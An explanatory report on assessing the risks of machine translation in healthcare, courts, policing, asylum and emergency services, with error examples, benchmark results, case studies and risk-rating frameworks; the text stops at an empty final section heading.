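# Assessing the risk of machine translation before using it in medicine, law and public services

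## What machine translation does and why its errors are hard to see

Machine translation is translation produced by software without a human translator. Examples include a phone app translating a menu and a chatbot translating an email into Polish. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that machine translation had more than a billion users by 2021 and that 99.97% of users are not professional translators. It also cites a UK survey in which a third of 2,520 public service professionals had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care but also in legal, emergency and police services. Few had had any training, and many relied on their own devices and on public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT.

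Some of that work is high-stakes, meaning that a translation error could harm someone's health, liberty, legal rights or access to an essential service. A free app gives its reader raw machine translation, which is output that no human has corrected.

### Two kinds of system

A neural machine translation system is a neural network that its developers have trained only to translate. Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator are the familiar names. The developers feed the network parallel text, that is, sentences together with human translations of them, and adjust its internal numbers until it assigns a high probability to the human version. Given a new sentence, the network converts it into numbers and then writes the translation one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the original sentence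 and the tokens already written. For an original $x$ and a translation made of tokens $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and so on, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid y_1, x) \times P(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2, x) \times \dots$

The software looks for a translation that makes this product large.

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is a general text generator that can translate. Its developers train it to continue text in many languages and then to follow instructions. It needs much less parallel text. Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2025) explain in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* that some text in each language, plus any parallel text that happens to be in the training data, is typically enough for reasonable quality. The user can then request a translation with a plain instruction. *UvA-MT's Participation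 in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a typical example, the University of Amsterdam's entry to the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, the annual event where research groups compare systems). The instruction tells the model that it is a professional translator, names the two languages and requests the translation with no explanations. The team then requests a second, better attempt and uses a language model to compare candidates in pairs. The model still translates by choosing probable tokens one after another, with the instruction now part of $x$.

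The two kinds are merging. Most teams in the 2025 competition used large language models, usually after training them further on translation, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A network trained on millions of well-formed sentences will nearly always produce another well-formed sentence, but whether a date comes out as the 4th or the 14th depends on a single token of the original. A sentence that loses its "not" is still grammatical. The American Translators Association says the software works on "probability—not meaning", a statement that Spulak (2025), in *Machine Translation*, repeats for US state courts. That is a bit unfair as a description of current models, which resolve a great deal of context correctly, but it is right about how they fail, because the output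 reads just as smoothly when it is wrong.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, an English sentence saying that two new nurses share the 100m men's world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated it into Czech using *sestra*, the everyday word for a nurse, which is feminine, even though "men's" indicates that the nurses are men.

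That sentence is one of 3,456 examples, across 109 languages, that contributors wrote to make leading systems fail, each with rules stating what a correct translation must get right. On the hardest text-only examples, an average of 7.3% of the models' translations passed. When Zouhar and colleagues put the rules into the prompt, 89.8% passed. When the models had to write their own rules first, only 13.0% passed. Some of the human rules nearly state the answer, so 89.8% overstates the models' ability. Still, the models seem to have been usually capable of producing the right sentence but had no indication of which word was the trap. A paper by the organisers of WMT's 2026 terminology competition, listed in the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, has a title that states a similar conclusion, that finding the terms is harder than using them.

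### What the errors look like

| Kind of error | The original | What the reader of the translation gets |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A hockey team won an exhibition match | The team won a match |
| Wrong sense of a word | *Babka*, the pastry | *Babka*, an old woman |
| Lost negation | The drug did not improve symptoms | The drug improved symptoms |
| Changed date | The hearing is on 4 March | The hearing is on 3 April |
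| Wrong legal term | The judge granted a continuance (a postponement) | The judge ordered the case to continue |
| Invented content | A supplement unites a "powerful pairing" of creatine and magnesium | The supplement "perfectly" combines magnesium with creatine "of outstanding efficacy" |

The hockey and creatine rows paraphrase real English-to-Chinese translations by the model Hy-MT2. Its maker, the Chinese company Tencent, published them in *Hy-MT3* (2026), the report on the model's successor. Zouhar and colleagues discuss the ambiguity of *babka*. The drug sentence adapts one from *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), which planted reversed negations, swapped names and added sentences in good translations to test whether scoring software would react. The date and continuance examples are invented, but Spulak points out that someone who misses a hearing because of a mistranslated date can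 face arrest or lose the case by default.

Tencent's team ran both models over 5,000 real-world texts and had AI judges list the errors. Mistranslations appeared in 56.0% of the older model's outputs and 31.8% of the newer one's. Omissions or additions fell from 21.2% to 5.5%, and wrong terms from 28.3% to 17.9%. These figures include trivial errors, so they are not rates of harm. For a hospital or a court, the errors that matter are critical ones, which could change what the reader does or decides in a harmful way. An error's category doesn't show whether it is critical. Dropping "exhibition" from a sports headline and dropping "not" from a dosage instruction are both omissions, but only the second is likely to cause harm.

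### Why the user cannot catch them

A nurse might write discharge instructions in English and use an app to translate them into Armenian. The nurse can't read the Armenian, and the patient sees normal-looking sentences but has no way to compare them with the English, so neither can check the translation. A professional translator could read both versions, and would usually also have specialist knowledge of the subject and a brief saying who will read the text and why. Sometimes people may not even know that a text was machine translated because, as Carpuat and colleagues note, a website or another program can run machine translation without notifying the user.

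Readers look for the wrong warning signs in machine translations. In the research that Carpuat and colleagues review, clumsy or unreadable output lowers people's trust more than errors of meaning do, although errors of meaning are more misleading to someone about to act on the text. Bad grammar used to be a rough warning that a translation might be wrong. As systems become more fluent, readers get that warning less often, even when the translation is wrong.

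Even bilingual readers can miss errors in a fluent translation. Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 annotators, each fluent in both languages, to score translations of 317 of their hard examples, first without the rules and then with them. Without the rules, the human translations averaged 81.4 out of 100 and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the comparison, averaged 77.0. With the rules, the human translations rose to 90.8 and Gemini's fell to 68.1. The gap grew from about four points to nearly 23 when annotators knew what to check. They may have given the rules too much weight after seeing them, and contributors had picked the examples for difficulty, but the result suggests that a bilingual colleague's quick glance is a weak check on a fluent translation.

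### What the translation is for

Readers can't ask questions about one-way written material, such as a leaflet or a court notice, so an error stays on the page until someone acts on it. However, there is time for someone to check the text before it goes out.

In a live exchange, such as at a reception desk or on an emergency call, there is no time to check the translation, but a puzzled face or an odd answer can reveal a problem, and the speakers can rephrase. Carpuat and colleagues describe how people adapt by repeating themselves and varying their words less. These repairs are imperfect, because speakers also misread each other's intentions and blame the other person for the software's mistakes. Speech adds another source of error, the automatic transcript. Spulak warns that transcription software struggles with soft or accented voices and that speech carries no punctuation. In Kocmi and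 colleagues' tests, speech was the hardest material to translate.

Purpose matters as much as format. Someone who translates an incoming letter for the gist, perhaps to find out which department should handle it, knows that a machine translated it and can ask for a proper translation if it matters. But someone who receives a translated consent form or eviction notice will treat it as the organisation's own words, so text that informs or binds people needs a higher standard of translation. Moorkens and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that Way proposed in 2013: the degree of automation should match the text's value, risk and shelf-life. On their account, a social media message that nobody will reread in two hours is probably low-risk, while a hospital's instructions to a patient are high-risk and need significant human oversight. Reading for the gist isn't automatically safe, because people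 can base decisions on it, as when a police officer skims a machine-translated message and decides that it contains no threat.

### Risk and domain suitability

The risk of a use has three parts: the likelihood of an error, the severity of its consequences and the number of people exposed to it. These need to be assessed separately, because two uses that mislead the same number of people on average can have very different outcomes. Suppose a health department translates one leaflet and sends it to 10,000 people, with a 1 in 200 chance that it contains a critical error. Another department translates 10,000 individual letters, each with that same chance. The expected number of people who receive a critical error is 50 in both cases (10,000 × 0.005). The leaflet will most probably mislead nobody, but there is a small chance that it will mislead everybody, and one careful check by a qualified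 translator removes most of that danger. The letters will almost certainly mislead some people, probably around 50, and finding them would require checking every letter. Severity also matters, because an error that leads 50 people to take the wrong dose is far worse than one that sends them to the wrong entrance.

A domain is a subject area together with its kinds of text, such as hospital discharge instructions or court forms. Domain suitability is whether a given system is good enough for a particular combination of text type, language pair and purpose. Calling a system "suitable for healthcare" makes no sense, because it might do well on appointment reminders in Spanish and badly on medication changes in Armenian.

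### How good current systems are, and why that is not enough

The best systems now translate general text in well-supported languages about as well as professional translators. In the WMT25 human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in 10 of 16 language pairs. By November 2026, AI judges in Tencent's comparison, published in *Hy-MT3*, scored the strongest large language models above 90 out of 100, even on 64 lower-resource languages (those with relatively little training text).

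The older WMT25 results varied much more by language and system than the headline result suggested. In Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and the best system 77.6. In Egyptian Arabic, the human translation scored 78.5, GPT-4.1 77.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.6. Human judges gave 3.2 to the system that automatic scoring had ranked first in that language. Newer models have probably closed some of these gaps, but nobody could have predicted from a general ranking which system would fail in which language.

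The phrase "as well as professional translators" also needs some care. In the human translations from WMT's 2022 to 2024 evaluations, Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of segments, depending on the language pair. Kocmi and colleagues say that the professionals who produce these translations do not necessarily check them as thoroughly as a sworn translation. So a system can equal the human benchmark and still fall short of what a court would require. The organisers also chose subjects, including news, social media and fiction, that annotators could judge without specialist expertise, which leaves out the vocabulary on which a prescription or a summons depends. In FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), which covers only English–Turkish scientific texts, models fell well behind human experts at following expert terminology.

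Average scores also hide the worst translations. Tencent's newer model averaged 91.3 on the 5,000 real-world texts, but 2.2% of its translations scored below 60. If an organisation's material resembled Tencent's, about 22 of every 1,000 translations it sent out would score that low, and the average would not show whether the errors were in greetings or doses. Medical and legal texts have been tested separately, and the results vary by language and system.

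The best scores in late 2026 belong to large language models that generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. The translate button on a website may well use a different system, in which case those scores don't apply to it. In Tencent's general tests, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 92.1 and Microsoft Translator 71.1. On Zouhar and colleagues' deliberately hard texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 42% and Google Translate under 3%.

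## What happens when it is deployed without assessment

An organisation that adopts a translation tool without testing it on its own messages doesn't know whether the tool can handle what its users write. The fullest account of the possible consequences comes from an emergency service in Ohio.

### An emergency text line in 55 languages

Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe the launch of a service that lets people text 911, the US emergency number, in 55 languages. Downing is a social worker whose team supports refugee and immigrant victims of crime and needed to know what to tell its clients about the service.

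The 911 centre serves a city of 900,000 people. It has accepted texts in English since 2019, for deaf and hard-of-hearing people and for anyone who cannot speak safely. Staff prefer voice calls, because they can hear distress and background noise, and ask people who text whether they can call instead. The city already provides human interpreters for calls, and they worked on about 4,000 of the 670,000 calls in 2024. The city intended translated texting as an additional option, but a local news report said that people could now text in their own language "instead of relying on language interpreters".

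None of the press coverage listed the 55 languages. Court and colleagues had to ask the centre for the list, and found that some of the county's most common languages were missing. Messages in non-Latin scripts worked only through one phone company, AT&T.

At the end of September 2025, Court and Downing visited the centre with two of Downing's colleagues, one a native speaker of Arabic and the other of Nepali. Each colleague brought phrases from real text messages, with typos, slang, dialect words and switches between languages, and both had trouble.

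The system supported only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in newspapers and official documents. Arabic speakers rarely text in it. They use their own dialects, and the system handled dialect words and spellings poorly. It recognised Nepali only in Devanagari, the script used in print. Most Nepali speakers in the area belong to the Bhutanese-Nepali community, and they text almost exclusively in Latin letters. Downing's colleague was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and could not find all the characters he needed.

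Two native speakers found this problem in one visit, but a standard benchmark would probably have missed it. If the benchmark's Nepali sentences are in Devanagari, a system can translate them all perfectly and still be useless to a Nepali speaker in Ohio reporting a kitchen fire.

The centre's staff had nothing that would have warned them. Their software supplier advertised its use of Microsoft's Azure cloud service to detect and translate languages, but it had given them no evaluation data or quality checks. Microsoft does not give them access to the model or its training data. Court and colleagues tried repeatedly but could not establish for certain what kind of model it was. Ohio has a detailed policy on how state bodies should buy and govern AI, but the city had no equivalent. The supplier's representative said the aim was to shorten response times for people with limited English, but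 nobody was evaluating whether the system did this.

The person texting also did not know that a machine was translating. Dispatchers see the original message beside the translation, but they usually can't read the original. The person texting sees neither the translation nor which language the software has detected. This removes a useful check, because someone who lives in Ohio and speaks Nepali probably knows more English than the dispatcher knows Nepali, and might notice a mistranslation. Court and colleagues accept the reasonable worry that notices and extra text would slow people down in an emergency, but say that somebody should test it.

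Their evidence covers one service soon after launch and a test of only a handful of phrases in two languages, so it gives no error rate. They report no cases of harm. The service also has a real purpose, since a person hiding from an attacker may be unable to speak to an interpreter. But the city had launched it for emergencies without knowing which residents could use it. Court and colleagues suggest that 911 may not be the best place to pilot language models, though they don't object to using them in emergency work.

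### Consent to a police search

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, a Kansas highway patrol trooper stopped a car on Interstate 70. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, was a native Spanish speaker, and the trooper used Google Translate to ask whether he could search the car. According to the news site Quartz, Cruz-Zamora was free to refuse but agreed, and police found 14 pounds of cocaine and methamphetamine. *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (Murguia, 2018) is the federal judge's opinion on the search.

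In the US, police can search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but the prosecution must prove that the consent was real. Zoukis, in *Federal Court Suppresses Evidence*, reports that a federal court found no unequivocal consent and thought it unreasonable for a trooper to rely on Google Translate to obtain it. A legal blog's note, *Officer’s attempt to use Google Translate to get consent to search car*, adds that the court refused to apply the good-faith exception, which can allow evidence to be used when an officer has made an honest and reasonable mistake. The court threw out the drugs as evidence.

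A federal court in Pennsylvania reached a similar result in *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* in 2021. Here too, an officer had used Google Translate to request a search, and it had produced the Spanish verb *registrar*. According to Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent*, the prosecution offered no evidence that *registrar* means "to search", and the court was not convinced that the translation was accurate. *Registrar* is an ordinary Spanish verb for a police search, so the app may have got the word right. But the officer had no way of knowing that, and had kept using the app after it began to produce nonsense. A police force that had tested a fixed Spanish sentence in advance, or printed a professionally translated consent form, could have given the judge evidence that its request was translated accurately.

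Police who use an untested translation app to request consent for a search can't predict whether a court will accept the resulting evidence. *Understanding the societal impacts of machine translation* (Vieira, O'Hagan and O'Sullivan, 2020), a review of 45 sources on medical and legal uses, describes two vehicle searches in which officers requested consent through Google Translate. A challenge to the search succeeded in one case and failed in the other.

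### Asylum claims and court documents

An asylum claim often depends on whether officials believe the applicant. They compare what the person said at the border, on the form and at the hearing, and a mistranslated date or name can look like a contradiction. Vieira and colleagues cite a US case in which an asylum seeker's credibility came into question after machine translations appeared on the application form. They also cite a UN report about a US border officer who typed every question on an immigration form into Google Translate and read the results aloud to a girl. The officer's Spanish was so poor that she had difficulty understanding the questions, and the interview would have failed even if the translation had been perfect.

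*A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities* (Wang, 2025) collects several press reports that show governments themselves building machine translation into the asylum process. In 2023 the Guardian reported on CBP One, an app that the US government then required asylum seekers to use to book a border appointment. Much of its Haitian Creole help page had no spaces between words and lacked the necessary accents. Anyone who reads Haitian Creole would have seen this at once, so it seems likely that no such person looked at the page before it was published.

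The BBC reported in 2019 that a manual for US immigration officers vetting refugees called pasting text into online translators "the most efficient approach". The manual noted that the tools occasionally miss dialect and colloquial language, but left each officer to decide whether to request a human translator. In 2023, Britain's Home Office sent asylum applicants a questionnaire of more than 50 questions that they had to answer in English, and recommended online translation tools to those who could not. Anyone who did not return the form within 20 working days risked having their claim treated as withdrawn. Applicants would be held responsible for any error in the English, even if they could not read it. Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, by contrast, treats machine-translated documents as non-compliant.

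These reports show that errors and bad instructions existed. They don't show how many people lost a claim as a result, and newspapers pick the most striking examples.

People can also use machine translation in a case without telling the court. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's commentary that quotes the judgment, describes an appeal that a UK immigration tribunal decided on 5 October 2026. The appellant had been refused protection. His witness, YR, had written a letter confirming that the appellant was a member of Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood. YR told the judge that someone had helped with the letter and that his daughter had translated it. The judge noticed that it ended with a leftover line of chatbot output, an offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format". When the judge asked about this, YR said that he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked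 his daughter to compare the two versions.

The judge thought it unfortunate that the tribunal had noticed this when the appellant's solicitors, who had filed the letter, had not. Nobody argued that the evidence deserved less weight because of the AI translation, so the case sets no precedent on that point. Lee does not mention any mistranslation. Worryingly, the judge would probably have had no reason to ask about the use of AI if YR had deleted one line before sending the letter.

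Spulak mentions a pilot in a US court in which the translation tool routinely translated "court" as the word for a sports court. Court users were confused, and the staff could not see why because they did not speak the language. One bilingual person checking a page of the court's usual phrases would have found the error before the pilot began.

### What UK public service workers use it for

The cases above are known because a judge, a journalist or a researcher noticed something odd. *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) looked at ordinary practice. This is the survey in which a third of 2,520 professionals said they had used machine translation at work. It ran from February to April 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people small sums to take part in research. Vieira invited members by sector and analysed detailed answers from 829 users. Prolific members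 are probably more comfortable with technology than their colleagues, so the true share could be lower. It could also be higher, because a few respondents who said they had never used machine translation at work went on to describe doing so.

Of the users, 56% had used machine translation to talk to someone in the same room, and 15% to publish or distribute information. Nearly all (96%) had used Google Translate. Users most often needed to translate English into Polish, although 93% were native English speakers and few knew any Polish. Even so, about 89% felt at least somewhat confident that they could overcome a language barrier this way.

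Respondents described some very consequential uses in their written answers. A pharmacy technician had used machine translation to give a patient dosing information after an operation, and a doctor had used it to write medication instructions. Police officers had used it to tell people they were under arrest. A trainee psychologist, who spoke English and some French, had used it to write letters to patients and often needed Vietnamese and Polish.

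Twenty-one people mentioned consent without being asked about it. Some had used machine translation for consent forms. Others had used a phone to explain a procedure, such as a blood test, and get the patient's agreement. Gestures can help, since a patient who sees the needle and holds out an arm has understood something, but they don't show whether the patient knows what the blood test is for, which the patient also needs to know.

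Detention under mental health law is harder still. In Britain, to "section" a person is to detain them in hospital under the Mental Health Act, which gives them rights, including a right to appeal. In one earlier case, Google Translate was used to read these rights to a detained patient. An interpreter told one mental health advocate that the written information from Google Translate was almost unintelligible. In tests in late 2024, Google Translate turned "to section you" into Portuguese as "to dry you", while DeepL and Microsoft's translator chose a verb meaning to cut or divide into sections. GPT-4 did much better, producing the Portuguese for "to be involuntarily admitted to hospital". However, Brazilian law distinguishes an involuntary admission, which a relative or someone else requests, from a compulsory one, which a judge orders, so a Brazilian patient could still misunderstand who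 had made the decision. GPT-4's Swahili version meant something like placing the person under special supervision, and a professional translator called it incorrect. Newer models may well translate this word better, but a hospital would have to test them to find out.

Unassessed use can also expose confidential information, regardless of translation quality. About 77% of the UK users had used a public website, and 58% had used their own devices. Biel (2026), in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation*, recalls that in 2017 the Norwegian oil company Statoil used a free online translator, which left contracts, dismissal letters and passwords searchable on Google. In 2016, a German journalist and a data scientist obtained supposedly anonymous browsing records. These included text that a police officer had entered into Google Translate during a fraud investigation, along with the officer's name and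 phone number.

### How organisations end up here

Staff often use machine translation without a decision from anyone in charge. In Vieira's survey, 68% of users said they typically decided for themselves to use it, and another 15% had gone along with someone who had already started using it. NHS guidance for primary care advises against machine translation, and some NHS trusts have said in reply to freedom of information requests that it is not in use. Yet 15% of users said their employer recommended it. Vieira suspects that many of them meant common practice among colleagues, not an official policy. If an employer bans machine translation but doesn't enforce the ban, individual staff still decide whether to use it.

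The Ohio service shows that an official decision isn't enough either. Microsoft supplied the translation, a software company packaged it, the city adopted it and dispatchers used it. Each could assume that someone else had checked the Nepali. Court and colleagues call this an accountability gap and think it is wider in policing and emergency response than in medicine or law, which already have systems for holding professionals responsible.

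Buyers who have no test results of their own rely on what the vendor says. An advertised figure such as "55 languages" is only the number of languages the software will accept and return some output for. It does not measure quality. Court and colleagues want vendors to state how accurate each language pair is under conditions like those of a real emergency. Vendors currently claim more in their marketing than they guarantee in their contracts. Google, for example, requires its cloud customers to display a notice disclaiming any warranty that its translations are accurate. A hospital that relies on the advertised list of languages may therefore have no guarantee of accuracy. Wang points out that such disclaimers also leave it unclear who is accountable when a translation causes harm.

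Time pressure also leads staff to use machine translation. One nurse told Vieira that professional translators have to be booked and are rarely available when a language barrier comes up. Other respondents described interpreters who never arrived, and a remote interpreting line that crashed while theatre staff were trying to position a patient on the operating table. A facilities manager said that most colleagues used Google Translate because telephone interpreters cost money. Some of these choices look sensible. A dementia support worker used the app to calm distressed patients who might otherwise have needed restraint and sedation, and a rough translation may well have been better for them than none. But the pressure on a nurse at 3 a.m. doesn't excuse the hospital, which knows that Polish-speaking patients will arrive at night and has had years to test how well the app translates the questions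 its nurses ask.

People, including lawyers, also trust the tools more than they have reason to. A 2024 survey of Polish legal practitioners by Setkowicz-Ryszka, summarised by Biel, found that they trusted general-purpose machine translation highly and had little awareness of its risks. Biel reports similar findings from Greece and Canada, where lawyers regularly used free tools and were very satisfied with them, and a substantial proportion corrected the output little or not at all. Biel gives no sample sizes for these surveys, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. Judges have also trusted these tools too much. In 2017 a New York court used Google Translate to confirm statements in Polish documents that one side had submitted without a translation.

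Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy when the user can't read the output. If the patient nods and the appointment ends, the nurse will remember that the app worked. Some people also believe that software is more objective than an interpreter. Court and colleagues met people who said they wanted "translation", not "interpretation", so that they would know word for word what the other person was saying. But word-for-word translation often loses the meaning, so an interpreter who rephrases a question may well be more accurate than a system that translates it literally.

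### Harm that nobody records

The 2020 review by Vieira and colleagues, whose search ended in March 2019, found no documented case in which machine translation had caused bad medical advice or another serious healthcare problem. Respondents to the later UK survey did not report any deaths or similar disasters either. This is mildly reassuring, but there are good reasons to expect such harm to go unrecorded.

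Suppose a patient misreads a machine-translated instruction, takes too little of a drug and returns to hospital a week later. Staff will record that the patient relapsed or did not follow the treatment. Nobody can connect the patient's return to the translation unless someone kept the text and noted that an app had translated it.

This kind of use became public in one British case, probably only because a coroner investigated the death of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old whose mother spoke limited English. Wang recounts that a clinician admitted using Google Translate instead of a telephone interpreter to say that the boy should go to hospital if he struggled to breathe again. The coroner concluded that the family should have received clear instructions through an appropriate translator. Mould in the family's home had caused the boy's illness, and nobody can say whether a better translation would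 have saved him.

The known legal cases are unrepresentative because they are the ones in which someone had a reason to contest the translation. In Kansas, the police found drugs and charged the driver, whose lawyer then had a strong motive to challenge the translation. If another driver had misunderstood the same question and let an officer search a car with no drugs in it, the search would never have reached a judge. Translation errors in hospitals may also go unnoticed, because there is usually no opposing lawyer and no recording.

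Published errors can also go unnoticed. In 2023 the Chinese version of New York City's planning website suggested that the Chinese Communist Party helped decide on local building projects, because Google Translate had mistranslated CPC, the abbreviation for the City Planning Commission. A planning department representative said that nobody they worked with had encountered such a problem before. The department may have taken a lack of complaints as a sign that the translations were fine.

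For these reasons, the cases cannot show how often harm occurs. They give a few failures but not the total number of uses. The UK survey allows a rough guess at how large that total might be. If "more than once a week" means twice a week and "a few times" a year means three, the 829 users used machine translation about 13,600 times a year in total. If 1 in 100 of those uses contained a critical error, a rate invented for illustration, there would be about 136 critical errors a year in this small group alone. A person who used the app three times a year would have only about a 3% chance of encountering one that year, and would probably not recognise it. The high satisfaction in the survey is therefore compatible with a critical error rate of 1 in 100, which no hospital would knowingly accept, and also with a rate close to zero.

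## Describing the use and rating its risk

"Machine translation in our hospital" is too broad to assess, because the same app may be harmless at the reception desk and dangerous in the pharmacy. An organisation has to assess one use at a time, and the first step is to describe that use in writing. A one-page description is enough, and the people who later check the law, choose test texts and design safeguards will work from it.

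### What the description contains

The right-hand column is an invented example, a hospital that wants to translate discharge instructions.

| Item | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text type | The kind of text or conversation, its length and who writes it | One or two pages from a template, with free-text lines about medicines that a nurse types |
| Languages | The direction, dialect and script | English into Eastern Armenian, in Armenian script |
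| Readers | Who reads the output and whether they know the original language | Patients and the relatives who care for them, most with little English |
| Action | What the readers will do or decide | Take or stop medicines, watch for warning signs, come back for an appointment |
| Time | How soon they need it | Within an hour |
| Reach | How many people see each text, and how many texts there are | One family per text, 600 texts a year |
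| Noticing and undoing | Who could notice an error, and whether there would be time to put it right | Patients can't compare the versions, and a wrong dose could do harm before the follow-up call |
| Confidentiality | Any personal or secret information | Names, diagnoses and medicines |
| Alternative | What happens without machine translation | A telephone interpreter reads the page aloud, and a written translation takes two days |

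The entries need to be specific. "Arabic" accurately described what the Ohio emergency line accepted, but it did not show that the software handled only the formal written variety.

What readers will do with a text matters more to its risk than the type of text, because a dangerous text can look trivial. *Translation risk management* (Ottmann and Canfora, 2020) describes a German hospital that stocked knee implants designed to be fixed with bone cement. A German sticker on the packages read "without cement" instead of "with cement". Staff shelved the implants accordingly, and surgeons fitted them without cement in 47 patients, most of whom needed a second operation. Nothing suggests that a machine produced the sticker. But anyone rating it as a two-word product label would have put it near the bottom of the list, and would have rated it higher after noting that surgeons use it to choose the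 implant.

Canfora and Ottmann (2015), in *Risikomanagement für Übersetzungen*, say that a risk assessment should look at the "text-in-situation". An international hotel chain and a small guesthouse may both give guests an information sheet for the same purpose, but a mistake in the chain's sheet has wider consequences. Way (2013), in *Traditional and Emerging Use-Cases for Machine Translation*, makes a similar comparison between payment terms on eBay and at the British department store John Lewis. Individual eBay sellers set their own terms, so buyers need an exact translation. Buyers trust John Lewis to treat them properly, so Way thinks raw machine translation might be good enough there. That reasoning doesn't apply to public services. Patients follow a hospital's instructions without checking because they trust them, which makes an error more dangerous.

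Canfora and Ottmann hold the organisation that orders a translation responsible for managing its risks, because a translation company can't know everything that will happen to the text. The same surely applies to a software vendor. *Im grünen Bereich* (Ottmann and Canfora, 2015) also recommends involving specialists who know the target country's conditions and law. For a public service, the nearest equivalent is a native speaker from the community that will use it.

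### How much human input a text needs

Way's 2013 rule of thumb was based on purpose, value and shelf life, but Moorkens and colleagues give the factors as value, risk and shelf life. Way also maintained that human input should always rise with the lifespan of the content, and quoted the rule again in 2018. The rule doesn't work for emergencies. A text message requesting an ambulance is useless an hour later, so by lifespan alone it would get the least human input. Adding risk as a factor fixes this problem, but someone then has to rate the risk.

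Way, who worked for the translation company Lingo24, sorted uses into three levels of service. Raw output was good enough for online chat, product listings and internal emails. Online help and manuals with little safety content needed light editing, which corrects the meaning and ignores the style. Contracts, patents and safety manuals needed full editing, to the standard of a human translation. Way saw little room for raw output in manufacturing, and gave the example of a garden centre in Essex that had put its safety manuals through Google Translate, which produced gibberish in Polish. A dumper truck overturned and crushed the leg of a Polish worker who had followed the instructions, and the firm was convicted and fined £5,000.

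The systems of 2013 were much worse than today's, so some of Way's placements are probably out of date, but the idea of levels is still useful. *Proposal for a Triple Bottom Line for Translation Automation and Sustainability*, a journal editorial, points out that automation is not all or nothing. A risk rating should therefore lead to a level of human input, ranging from none to a human doing all of the translation.

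Canfora and Ottmann reach a similar conclusion from ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. They criticise the translation industry's standard for prescribing a single process for every text, which may give clients a false sense of security. They want the risk to determine the process. The aim is a sensible balance, because an organisation can't remove all translation risk unless it stops translating.

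According to their later guide, an organisation can avoid a risk by not going ahead, accept it if it is low enough, share it with an insurer or a contractor, or reduce it. If a hospital shares the risk through insurance, the policy may pay for the harm but does not protect the patient from it.

### What can go wrong

Canfora and Ottmann distinguish three levels of risk in neural machine translation. Errors can harm clients and readers, it may be unclear who is liable for that harm, and confidential data can leak, especially through free online tools. As the Statoil leak showed, the risk to confidentiality has nothing to do with accuracy, so confidentiality works better as a condition that a tool must meet than as another score to add up.

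Ottmann and Canfora call a translation error "safety-critical" if it could lead to injury or death. The term covers certain errors of meaning, number and terminology, but not spelling or punctuation mistakes. *Übersetzungen richtig bewerten* (Ottmann and Canfora, 2017) gives the example of a Swiss painkiller leaflet whose Italian version left out the word "not", so parents read that children under nine could take the tablets. The definition suits medicines and machinery but is too narrow for a court or an asylum office, where an error can deprive someone of their liberty without injuring them.

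Errors can harm the organisation. The same article cites a study of product inspections in which translation errors, or differences between language versions, led to withdrawal and a sales ban in every case and to a recall in two thirds of cases.

In *Risk Management in Translation*, Pym defines risk more broadly, as the probability that the whole act of communication fails, so even an accurate translation can fail. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Melbourne needed public health information for people who spoke more than 270 languages at home. The authorities at first employed only certified translators because they assumed that wrong medical terms were the main danger. The translations arrived too late to be useful, and they appeared in print and on websites while people were getting their information from social media. Some communities didn't trust them. The government then broke its own policy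 and passed messages through doctors and religious leaders who spoke the languages but had no training in translation. A rating based only on accuracy can miss the reason why a message fails, so the description needs entries for time and readers. The example doesn't show that the doctors and religious leaders translated well.

The reference article *Risk in translation* divides the research on risk into studies of how translators make decisions, such as Pym's, and studies of the economics of risk in the translation industry, such as Canfora and Ottmann's. Neither approach was developed for a public body deciding whether its staff may use a translation app, so both need some adaptation.

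*Risiken der außerinstitutionellen (maschinellen) Rechtsübersetzung* (Griebel, 2024) catalogues the sources of risk in legal translation from the point of view of the companies and freelancers who provide it. Four groups of risks come directly from the job: the languages, the text, the client's order and the translation process. Five more come from the circumstances around it: legal consequences, time, the market, money and reputation. A court can skip most of the material on market competition, but three of the other points are very useful.

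Griebel calls a language high-risk for machine translation if the system lacks a large and specific enough body of text for the field of law in question, so a language can be low-risk for contracts and high-risk for criminal law. Griebel's example is a Swiss book on administrative criminal law, which a translation company translated from French into German with its own system. Both languages have plenty of training text, but in a passage on whether an offender is punishable, the system used an everyday German word for being of unsound mind instead of the term in the Swiss criminal code. It also translated the surname Noël as *Weihnachten*, "Christmas". An editor would probably notice the mistranslated name in a footnote, but would need legal knowledge to catch the wrong term.

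Another factor is how widely a text's effects could reach. Griebel, adapting a scheme by Scott and O'Shea, distinguishes effects on individuals, larger groups and states. A text can move between these levels. For example, private investors' contracts for Argentine bonds ended up in cases against Argentina before several countries' highest courts.

The third is time, because a text's legal status can change after translation. Griebel imagines a German bank and a small firm in Alsace that want to understand a draft loan contract. They pay for machine translation with light editing, which is reasonable for a draft, and never order a better version. Years later, the borrower relies on that translation in a court dispute with the bank. The original risk rating, though right for a draft, is wrong for a translation used as evidence.

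### Reliance on the machine, and the alternative

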